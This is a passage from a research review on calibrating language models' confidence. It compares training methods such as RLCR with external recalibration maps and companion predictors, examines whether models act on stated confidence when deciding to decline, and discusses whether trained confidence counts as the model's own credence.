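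On HotpotQA, RLCR's total confidence across different answers to the same question clustered around 100%. The model learned this consistency without a direct incentive, because the reward scores each answer separately. On data sets it hadn't trained on, its totals often exceeded 100%, though by less than those of the model trained only for correctness. A user could run this check on a new task without knowing the correct answers and detect some overconfidence. The check would miss a model that always gives the same wrong answer at 90% confidence, because the total wouldn't exceed 100%.

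### A companion network

Like Ma and colleagues, Ni and colleagues think that accuracy and calibration interfere with each other when one model is trained for both. Their method, CoCal, trains the model only for correctness and trains a small companion network on the responses the model produces during training.

The model, Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on mathematics for 120 steps. At each step it answered 256 questions eight times each, and an automatic checker graded all 245,760 responses from the run. The companion is a network with four hidden layers that learns by minimizing squared error. Its inputs are the model's internal state at the last token of a response and the average state over the whole response. Running it takes about 0.2 milliseconds per response.

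The fairest comparison in the study is with a predictor of the same design that is trained only after the model's training is finished. It gets the same number of responses to the same questions, but all of them come from the final model. The table adds both predictors, and two signals that need no training, to the earlier comparison of RLCR and DCPO on competition-style mathematics and factual questions. Neither predictor was trained on factual questions.

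| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.843 | 0.559 | 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten responses | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Predictor trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| Companion | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |

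On mathematics, the companion and RLCR were almost equally well calibrated. On factual questions, RLCR's calibration error more than tripled, while the companion's hardly changed. RLCR's ECE on those questions was higher than the 0.24 that would have resulted from giving every answer a confidence of 54%, the RLCR model's accuracy on the mathematics tests.

The version of the companion in the table is biased toward low confidence, which helps when questions are hard. Its training target is zero for a wrong response and, for a right one, the share of the eight responses that were right. If the model solves a problem half the time, the targets average only 25%. But this bias doesn't explain much of the result. Another version, trained on plain right-or-wrong labels, doesn't have the bias, and its ECE on three of the factual data sets averaged 0.08, against 0.07 for the version in the table.

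RLCR's accuracy in mathematics was also 9.9 percentage points lower than the correctness-trained model's, at 53.9% against 63.8%. Asking for a confidence accounts for part of the gap, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments, since it lowered the correctness-trained model's accuracy to 60.2%. About three-quarters of the gap came from two contests with only 70 problems between them. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, RLCR came within two points of the correctness-trained model on three of the sets, including one of those two contests. The smaller model did lose accuracy under these settings, but training confidence doesn't seem to always cause such a loss.

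### Why the two studies disagree

When the training task was mathematics, both studies found that RLCR and a predictor trained afterwards ranked answers on new tasks about equally well. Damani and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.60 for RLCR and 0.57 for the better classifier. Ni and colleagues reported 0.67 for RLCR and between 0.65 and 0.67 for the predictor, depending on its targets. Damani and colleagues also found similar calibration errors, 0.25 for RLCR and 0.27 for the classifier, but Ni and colleagues found a larger error for RLCR (0.354) than for the predictor (0.176).

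The choice of test questions probably explains much of this. All five of Ni and colleagues' factual data sets were hard for the model, with accuracy between 11% and 57%, so a method that leaned towards low confidence would do well on average. Accuracy on Damani and colleagues' data sets ranged from about 12% on SimpleQA to about 90% on CommonsenseQA. After training on mathematics, their squared-error classifier had a far better ECE than RLCR on SimpleQA (0.11 against 0.54), which is consistent with Ni and colleagues' results. On CommonsenseQA, the classifier did worse than RLCR (0.45 against 0.34).

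It is less clear how much the starting model matters. Damani and colleagues mostly used a base model, while Qwen3-8B had already had extensive further training. But they also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on HotpotQA. On new tasks, this matched the accuracy of training for correctness, at about 65.5%, and cut ECE from 0.29 to 0.17. So the model alone can't explain the accuracy that RLCR lost in the other study, and the mathematics training or its settings must have contributed.

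The predictors also had different information. Damani and colleagues' classifiers took the text of a solution as input, and their only predictor based on internal states was a linear probe, which did poorly even on HotpotQA. Ni and colleagues gave a deeper network a fuller summary of the internal states. They also tested a version given the question but not the response, and its AUROC on factual questions was 0.650, close to RLCR's 0.666. RLCR's confidence therefore separated right from wrong factual answers hardly better than a prediction based on the question alone.

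A predictor's training data may matter most. The main difference between the companion and the predictor trained afterwards is that the companion also learns from responses from early in training, when the model made more mistakes. With these early responses, ECE on factual questions fell from 0.176 to 0.104 and AUROC rose from 0.651 to 0.725. Ni and colleagues suggest that learning from the early mistakes reduces overconfidence, but note that the two sets of responses also differ in other ways.

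RLCR also learns from the whole history of training, while Damani and colleagues' classifiers were trained only on the finished model's outputs. The same researchers also tried training the finished model's confidence without changing its answers. On the six new data sets, this gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.25, about as poor as the classifier and clearly worse than RLCR's 0.68 and 0.21. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that confidence generalizes better when it is learned from the whole of a model's training, whether the learning happens inside the model or outside it.

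Ni and colleagues ran the companion after training, replaying in order the internal states and grades they had saved. Any analyst who keeps such records could do the same, so post hoc recalibration can also learn from early mistakes.

### Adding the missing map

Neither study's baselines include the simplest alternative, an external map fitted to the model's stated confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) came closer by applying four maps to both trained and untrained models: temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling.

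Their training method, DART, begins with pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to have a single meaning. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, the researchers average the difference between the model's internal states on the two sentences, which gives a direction associated with that kind of ambiguity. They then fine-tune the model on ordinary questions with a penalty for changing its internal states in any direction other than these four. The penalty is strongest where the model already gives the right answer a high probability. They measure confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, not as a number the model states.

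Fine-tuning improved calibration considerably without any post hoc recalibration map. On open-ended questions, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a smoothed version of ECE for Llama 3.3 70B from 0.543 to 0.127, and DART reduced it to 0.090. Penalizing changes outside randomly chosen directions gave 0.136, so the ambiguity directions added something, but most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning.

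The maps also substantially reduced calibration error in models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Applying a map after fine-tuning often improved the results further, though the two gains weren't consistently additive. To compare models after mapping, Nikas and colleagues used a measure that rewards both calibration and good decisions about when to trust an answer. On that measure, the advantage of fine-tuning generally remained after mapping in all seven models they tested. Because the maps barely change how answers rank by confidence, the remaining advantage comes mostly from better information about which answers are right. Where fine-tuning had only corrected the scale of the confidence scores, a map could do the same with far fewer resources.

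The maps had an advantage on TruthfulQA. The researchers fitted them to graded answers from TruthfulQA itself and scored them on questions left out of the fit, but reused models fine-tuned on exam questions similar to MMLU. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a map fitted to one task works on a new one. Stated confidence was less well calibrated to begin with, and fine-tuning generally improved it less.

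### Maps on unfamiliar data

Ni and colleagues' figures for token probability suggest that a recalibration map fitted on one task can fail badly on another. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this confidence averaged 82% and the model was right 86% of the time. On SQuAD it averaged 87%, but the model was right only 32% of the time. A map fitted on the mathematics problems would probably have lowered such values little, if at all, and left the factual answers on SQuAD overconfident by about 50 points.

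Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured the effect directly, though on a different kind of model. The model, Laya, reads a passage and a list of options, such as categories for a customer complaint, and gives each option a probability rather than writing text. They tested it on 1,065 items that a language model had written and labeled, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that language model's labels.

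A single temperature made Laya's calibration worse even when the data sets were not new, raising overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The questions needed opposite corrections, because Laya was overconfident by 22 points on those with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A separate temperature for each type of question lowered the average ECE across types from 0.143 to 0.073. When Khan and Misri fitted these temperatures on six of their seven test sets and applied them to the seventh, in rotation, the average was 0.099. They also tested 33 versions of the model. Separate temperatures helped 31 of them when the fitting and test items came from the same sets, but only 21 when a whole set was new.

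They then altered the text, for instance by adding typing errors or cutting passages in half. Putting everything in capitals did the most damage. The table shows average ECE across question types for the original Laya and for Maya-v1, a version they had fine-tuned on similar items. The maps use histogram binning.

| Model | Clean text, no map | Capitals, no map | Capitals, map fitted on clean text | Capitals, map fitted on capitals |
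|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Maya-v1 | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

Fine-tuning had made Maya-v1 well calibrated on clean text, but its calibration error more than tripled when the letters changed case. A recalibration map fitted on clean text achieved 63% of the possible improvement for Laya and only 38% for Maya-v1. That difference makes sense because Maya-v1 was already well calibrated on clean text, so the map had little to correct there, and the model became overconfident only when the text changed. The result shows that good calibration in a model's own weights can be as fragile as a recalibration map. It doesn't show that a method such as RLCR would fail in the same way, because Khan and Misri fine-tuned Maya-v1 to choose the right option, not to report calibrated confidence.

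### Calibrators meant to travel

A recalibration map fails on a new task when the same confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. A few graded answers from the new task can reveal the change. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, get these from the labeled examples that people often already include in a prompt to show a model how to classify something. The model in effect predicts each label before seeing it, so its probabilities can be checked against the actual label.

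Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small network with about 600,000 parameters. At each example, it receives the model's two highest probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, the probability the model gave the previous correct label, and the squared error of that probability. It uses this running record to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the actual question is right. During training, the researchers ignored its estimates for the first five examples so that it would learn to rely on the record rather than memorize particular tasks.

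Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten classification tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. It reduced average ECE by 41% to 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal states are not public, ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5% when the examples were chosen at random. CalibFormer also did better than a temperature fitted to the same examples. So external calibration can work on new tasks and new models, but this method needs a fixed list of possible labels, the model's probability for each one, and some labeled examples, whereas RLCR was tested without any labels from the new task.

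Labels may not be available at all. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, by Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), replaces them with agreement between two answers to the same question. One answer supplies a confidence, such as its token probability, and the other is used only to check whether the two agree. Isotonic regression then maps the confidence to the rate of agreement.

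A single pair says little about one question, but across many questions the yes-or-no results average out to the right rate. If *B* is 1 when the two answers agree, *S* is the unknown chance that a new answer would agree with the first, and *U* is the original confidence, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U].$$

The analyst can therefore refit the map for each new task from ungraded questions, and needs only one answer per question once the map is in use. Zollo and colleagues report much better calibration across nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions. They also prove that the error measured against agreement shrinks as the number of questions grows. The proof can't guarantee calibration against accuracy, because a model may consistently give the same wrong answer.

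Ni and colleagues' results show that this remaining gap can be large. On mathematics, their model's answers agreed with one another 74% of the time and were right 64% of the time. On factual questions, the rates were 63% and 31%. Even a map that predicted agreement perfectly would have been overconfident by about 32 points on the factual questions, which is roughly as miscalibrated as RLCR.

### A fair test

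A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one for correctness alone and the other for both correctness and calibrated confidence. The researchers would save every graded response from both runs, including the early mistakes, so that external methods could learn from as many responses as the trained confidence did. As in Hager and colleagues' recipe, some questions would have to be held out of training to fit the recalibration maps. The labels for those questions should be available to every method, including as extra data for training the second copy's confidence.

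Each method should also be compared with others that can use the same information, since a map of stated confidence requires only the model's text, while a companion requires its internal states. If the trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, the external predictor should have access to one too, and both should use similar amounts of computation. It would help to have every predictor assess the same set of answers, because otherwise a difference in confidence is hard to separate from a difference in what the two copies got right.

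A direct comparison should test both copies with and without an external map that corrects their stated confidence, which neither Damani and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues did. If the calibration-trained copy still has a higher AUROC on a new task, training has added information to its confidence that the other copy's lacks. If the copies have the same AUROC but the trained one needs less correction when the task changes, it has learned to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the task. If a map fitted on the original task makes the two equally good on the new one, training has done nothing that the map couldn't do.

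A comparison should test all methods on the same new tasks, with both easy and hard questions, so that a method can't score well by reporting low confidence everywhere. It should test each method first with no labels from those tasks and then with the same small number, perhaps 20, since a recalibration map that fails without labels may recover quickly with a few. It should report ECE and AUROC separately for each data set, alongside accuracy and the ECE of a constant forecast fitted on the original task.

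## Does the model use the confidence it reports?

Users can judge how far to trust an answer from the confidence a model reports, but the model may not act on that confidence itself. A doctor who is 60% sure of a dose would normally look it up before prescribing it. A model could be right on 60% of the answers it marks "60%", while unrelated internal states determine whether it answers, checks its work or says it doesn't know.

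Neither an external map nor Ni and colleagues' companion network can change this, because the model behaves as before unless someone feeds the corrected number back to it. Training alters the model itself, so it could change the model's behavior as well as the number it reports. The easiest behavior to study is declining to answer, because a model that uses its confidence should decline more often when that confidence is low.

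### Confidence and declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied models declining to answer questions, in four phases. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion on SimpleQA questions, which they converted to multiple choice with four options.

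In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 questions and could not decline. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling that they had fitted on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 57% of them and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% of all the questions in phase 1. When its scaled token probability in phase 1 was 10 points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. This probability predicted declining much better than the question's difficulty or content, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. The researchers recorded the probability before they offered the option to decline,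 so that option can't have influenced it.

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and less often when their phase 1 confidence was higher. But they didn't apply the rule accurately. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%. The estimated switching point was 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o, so all of them were too cautious at that level of confidence.

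The wording of the instruction also mattered. Gemma almost never declined under the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma decline most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

### Changing the internal signal

These results are correlations, and some other property of a question might both lower confidence and make the model decline. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma's internal states, using a technique called activation steering. A model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers at each layer. They averaged these lists over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored an answer over declining, and over 25 on which it favored an answer only slightly. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of internal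 states. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the time. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. As Gemma declined less often, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%, as one would expect if it was answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

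Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting between declining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. They conclude that confidence drives the decision to decline.

The intervention clearly controls whether Gemma declines, but it is less clear that it works by changing Gemma's confidence in being right. The researchers chose their 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the resulting direction may partly represent a preference for answering, whatever the chance of being right. The 67% estimate has a similar problem, because a shift of probability toward declining is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than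 any answer.

### What does each signal add?

Stated confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy than scaled token probability. Across the four models, its ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for scaled token probability, and its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But stated confidence predicted declining about as well as scaled token probability did. The table shows how well different phase 1 signals predicted declining in phase 2, measured by pseudo-R² (higher means a better fit). Every row also includes the controls for question difficulty, question content and the Wikipedia search.

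| Signal | GPT-4o | Gemma | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| Raw token probability | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Scaled token probability | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Stated confidence | 0.148 | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Scaled token probability and stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.233 | 0.155 |

In all four models, each signal helped explain the decision beyond what the other explained. Stated confidence still helped after the researchers corrected its scale with isotonic regression, which cut its ECE to 0.03 or less. Much of the decision remained unexplained even with both signals. Gemma's internal state just before it answered in phase 1 contained further information about whether it would later decline, but Kumaran and colleagues could not identify what that information was.

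The table also shows that temperature scaling made confidence a much better predictor of whether a model declined to answer. For GPT-4o, pseudo-R² rose from 0.063 to 0.153. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that scaling gives a better measure of the model's internal confidence. If they are right, fitting the correction only to accuracy also brings the confidence score closer to whatever guides the model's behavior.

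But a change of scale could produce the same improvement. The statistical model assumes that each extra point of confidence has the same effect on the log-odds of declining, while raw token probabilities tend to bunch near 100%, where tiny differences can matter a great deal. For example, if two answers to two-option questions have raw probabilities of 99% and 99.99%, GPT-4o's fitted temperature of 4.1 turns these into 75% and 90%, so a gap of about one point becomes a gap of 15.

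The researchers tried to rule this out by standardizing both signals, shifting and stretching each to have the same average and spread. But this leaves the bunching in place and can't affect how well such a model fits. A better check would enter the raw probability as log-odds, or compare how well the raw and scaled signals rank the questions by the chance of declining. Temperature scaling uses only the language model's original probabilities, so the result shows that those probabilities contain more information about declining than is apparent on their raw scale. It doesn't show that the language model itself computes or uses the corrected number.

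### Confidence in being right, or readiness to answer?

Stated confidence may predict behavior because it partly measures the model's commitment to its answer, as well as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence before telling them about a further choice. He then showed each model its answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

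Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness. For confidence stated as a phrase, the AUROC was higher for the choice than for correctness by 0.05 to 0.26 across four models and two sets of questions, with a median difference of 0.13. For scaled token probability, the median difference was 0.02.

This pattern could arise even if a model's stated confidence is a noisy estimate of its chance of being right. If the model withdraws any answer whose stated confidence falls below some threshold, that confidence will predict the choice better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer.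 A noisy estimate could leave a similar remainder, though, because its errors would affect the model's choices without being related to correctness.

On either account, stated confidence is linked to behavior, but the model may not be using the written number itself. Kumaran suggests that one internal state affects both the number and the later choice, and found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed its choices. If both do depend on one state, training the number to match accuracy might change that state and therefore the model's behavior. The training might equally change only the number, so that it no longer reflects the state that guides the model's choices.

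### When mistakes become more expensive

A model can decline its least confident answers and still respond badly to a change in the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, declining would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost λ points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance *c* of being right satisfies

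$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

When the penalty for a mistake is one point, a model should therefore answer if it is at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% for a ten-point penalty and 99% for a 100-point penalty. But the models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

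The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of ten or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but didn't use it. However, declining every question would have scored zero, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the formula. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from answering less often, not from choosing well which questions to answer.

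These findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. In phase 4 of their study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold itself, whereas Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty for a mistake and left the models to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also had to reword their instruction before Gemma would follow it. A model may have an internal signal that affects its decisions without being able to adjust those decisions sensibly when the situation changes.

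### Is training a repair?

Calibration training may improve stated confidence by connecting it to information the model already has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives evidence that this connection is weak in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes on a model's internal states to predict how often it would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts and how much confidence it would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

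Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be almost at right angles, so the probes had little more in common than chance would produce. Comparing a single pair of directions could miss a connection spread over many dimensions, so the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. They could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before.

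The two sets of directions aren't completely separate. Some combinations of them correlated at up to 0.40 across questions. When the researchers defined the directions by contrasting high and low values instead of training probes, the cosine similarity also depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in one response.

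The researchers describe poor calibration as a failure to read out a signal that is already present. To fix this, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, then steered the model along its confidence direction until it stated roughly that number. On mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The model only states an estimate that the analyst supplies, as with Mielke and colleagues' chatbot.

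Training could make such a repair permanent by teaching the model to use its internal accuracy signal when it states its confidence. This would fit ConfTuner's results, because ConfTuner needed few examples and raised the discrimination of stated confidence only to about the level of P(True). But training could also have taught the model to estimate difficulty from cues in the question instead. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether training strengthens the link between the two directions, and whether altering the accuracy signal then changes the stated confidence. The steering study included no models trained for calibrated confidence.

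The accuracy signal may reflect mostly how difficult the question is. The researchers measured it before the model began its answer and used it to predict the success rate over many attempts. It could therefore identify questions the model usually gets wrong without indicating whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

The confidence that models state can also depend very little on their answers. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B the same question with different answers, and the probabilities of each confidence rating often barely changed. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler, the models they tested still tended to report high confidence.

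Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, rewarding a large difference in confidence between the two. After training, confidence dropped sharply when filler replaced the answer. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, which it hadn't trained on. So training can make stated confidence depend on the answer, at least in models of this size.

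Seo and colleagues argue that a main cause of overconfidence is that the model ignores its own answer when it reports confidence. Their results show that correcting this helps, but they don't show that it matters more than other causes. Gemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training with ConfTuner, which has no special term for comparing answers. Its AUROC on MMLU was 0.76, against 0.66.

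Models also report more confidence in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models each option on a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message. Presenting an option as the model's own raised its confidence by an average of 18 points when the model stated a percentage and 27 points when it chose a phrase. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 11 and 22 points.

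The researchers presented all four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers, and the extra confidence can't come from a memory of having worked them out. Part of it may come from the wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Presenting a model's answer as the user's also improved calibration, so users have a simple way to reduce overconfidence without changing the model.

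### Which tasks, or which attempts?

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, so it has more occasions to use its confidence. If it could tell early that an attempt was going badly, it could start again or ask for help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to state at every step the chance that its current attempt would succeed. The main tests used ALFWorld, where the agent completes household tasks by typing commands. During reinforcement learning, the agent made six attempts at each task, and most versions of the reward used the squared error between its confidence and the final result.

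ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But discrimination improved too. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

This AUROC combines an agent's ability to recognize which tasks are too hard for it with its ability to recognize which of several attempts at the same task will fail. Hathidara then separated the two and found that the improvement was in recognizing hard tasks. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable gain for any reward. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

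In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training helped the agent judge its attempts. The AUROC for attempts at the same game rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole episode. Models may therefore be able to learn to judge individual attempts, though this seems harder than learning which tasks are difficult.

The agent's confidence was also useful to an outside controller. Before training, 49% of the most confident 10% of early steps in ALFWorld came from successful attempts. After training, 56% to 66% did. But Hathidara used the confidence only to select steps after the fact, and didn't test whether the agent itself changed course when its confidence was low.

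### Would a trained model act on its confidence?

No published study appears to have tested whether a model trained to report calibrated confidence then acts on it. It might not, because the training methods reward the reported number rather than the behavior that should follow from it. RLCR, for example, gives the model no credit for declining a question it will probably get wrong, and Rewarding Doubt trains only the confidence rating.

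The closest evidence that a model uses the confidence it reports comes from Jang and colleagues, who found that their models checked their own work when confidence was low. But hard questions could lead to both low confidence and more checking, even if neither affected the other.

A direct test could repeat the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues before and after calibration training. It would be most informative on questions where training greatly changed the stated confidence but left the answer the same. Suppose a model gives the same answer at 90% confidence before training and at 40% afterwards. If it must decline whenever its confidence is below 70%, it should decline after training. If it still answers, training has changed the confidence it states but not how it decides whether to answer.

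Any training may change how often a model declines to answer, so the test would also need a second copy trained only for correctness. Neither copy should receive training in when to decline. Researchers could then vary the penalty for mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did, to see whether the calibrated copy adjusts its decisions more sensibly than the other copy.

If the calibrated copy did decline in line with its new confidence, steering could show whether one internal state controls both the reported number and the decision to decline. The researchers would look for the direction associated with the trained number in prompts that don't mention declining, which avoids the ambiguity in the Gemma experiment, and then steer the model along it. If one state controls both, the number and the decision should change together, which would bear on whether the confidence is the model's own. If only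 the number changed, something else would be guiding the decision.

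## Does training make the confidence the model's own?

A model trained to write "70%" where it used to write "90%" may have become less sure, or it may only have learned to write a different number. Telling these apart requires an account of what makes a number the model's own credence, or degree of belief, and philosophers don't agree on such an account even for people.

### Measuring a credence and eliciting a useful number

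Keeling and Street distinguish two things researchers might be doing when they get a confidence score from a model. They might be measuring a credence, in which case there is a fact about how sure the model is, and the score can differ from it. Or they might be eliciting a score that is useful because it is calibrated, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the model. For example, a hospital that wants to know which answers to double-check needs only a useful score.

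Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean to measure credences, because many of them say they want honest models, and an honest report has to match what the model internally holds. But a good calibration score can't show that they have succeeded, because it compares the model's stated confidence with the share of right answers, not with a credence. A model with a credence of 90% in answers that are right 70% of the time would get a perfect score by writing "70%", even though it would be misreporting its credence.

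The standard for having a credence is also demanding. Keeling and Street think that when researchers attribute credences to models, they mean a real internal state that helps cause behavior, as a person's confidence does, though it is realized in a computer instead of a brain. Many economists use a weaker standard, treating credences as whatever numbers make sense of an agent's choices.

Keeling and Street doubt that any of the usual signals reliably measures a model's credences, or degrees of belief. Developers train models to reproduce human language, so a model might write "I'm 75% sure" whether or not it had credences. The number is also a random draw from several that the model could have written. Repeating the question helps to correct for this randomness. If most of 100 reports fall between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is a reasonable guess, but nobody has explained why the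 reports should cluster around the credence. Token probabilities have a different problem, because they apply to words rather than to propositions, as credences do. One can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure", but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

People's reports are imperfect measurements too. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a speaker being challenged for talking about a model's beliefs. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This similarity between people and models doesn't make the models' reports any more trustworthy.

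Keeling and Street's discussion of temperature bears most directly on ownership. The temperature a user chooses affects how often the model gives each answer. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences, if it has any, are encoded in its weights, so the user's setting can distort the evidence about them. They suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, usually 1, because that value isn't arbitrary. This suggests a simple answer, that whatever training puts into the weights belongs to the model, while a temperature chosen by the user is external to it.

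### The case for training

After training, the network that produces the answer also produces the 70% confidence, which an analyst previously had to calculate from the model's original rating of 90%. The number is now part of the model's text, so the model can refer to it in later reasoning. The model may also give different confidence to two answers it used to rate at 90%, whereas a post hoc map gives both the same corrected value. If a person did all this, most people would readily say that the person was 70% sure.

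This argument combines three claims: the number comes from the weights, it draws on the model's own states, and the model can use it. The corresponding features occur together in ordinary human belief, so we seldom have reason to ask which of them matters, but engineers can separate them in language models.

### A temperature folded into the weights

In the last step before a model chooses a token, a matrix *W* multiplies the model's final internal state *h*. This gives a logit for each token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, as Mattei and Loureiro define it, multiplies every logit by the same constant, 1/*T*. It makes no difference whether one does this after multiplying by the matrix or before:

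$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Wh}{T}\right) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W}{T}\,h\right).$$

An analyst who fits a temperature of 2.5 to graded answers can apply it as a separate setting, or divide every number in the model's final matrix by 2.5 and leave the setting at 1. The two resulting systems give identical next-token probabilities after any text, even though the correction is an external map in the first and part of the weights in the second.

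*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as adding a linear layer to a frozen network, and two consecutive linear layers can always be merged into one. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) perform a similar merger as standard preparation for studying a model, folding the scale factors of one step into the matrices that follow.

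A correction therefore can't become the model's own just by being in the weights. If the corrected probability was the analyst's estimate while the temperature was a separate setting, it is hard to see how moving that constant into the weights could turn the estimate into the model's credence. If it did, whether the confidence was the model's own would depend on where an engineer stored a number.

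Choosing the training temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, the altered model gives the corrected probabilities. At 0.4 it gives the original ones, because dividing by 2.5 and then by 0.4 is the same as dividing by 1. Someone would need to know how the weights were altered to work out that 0.4 now matches the original training.

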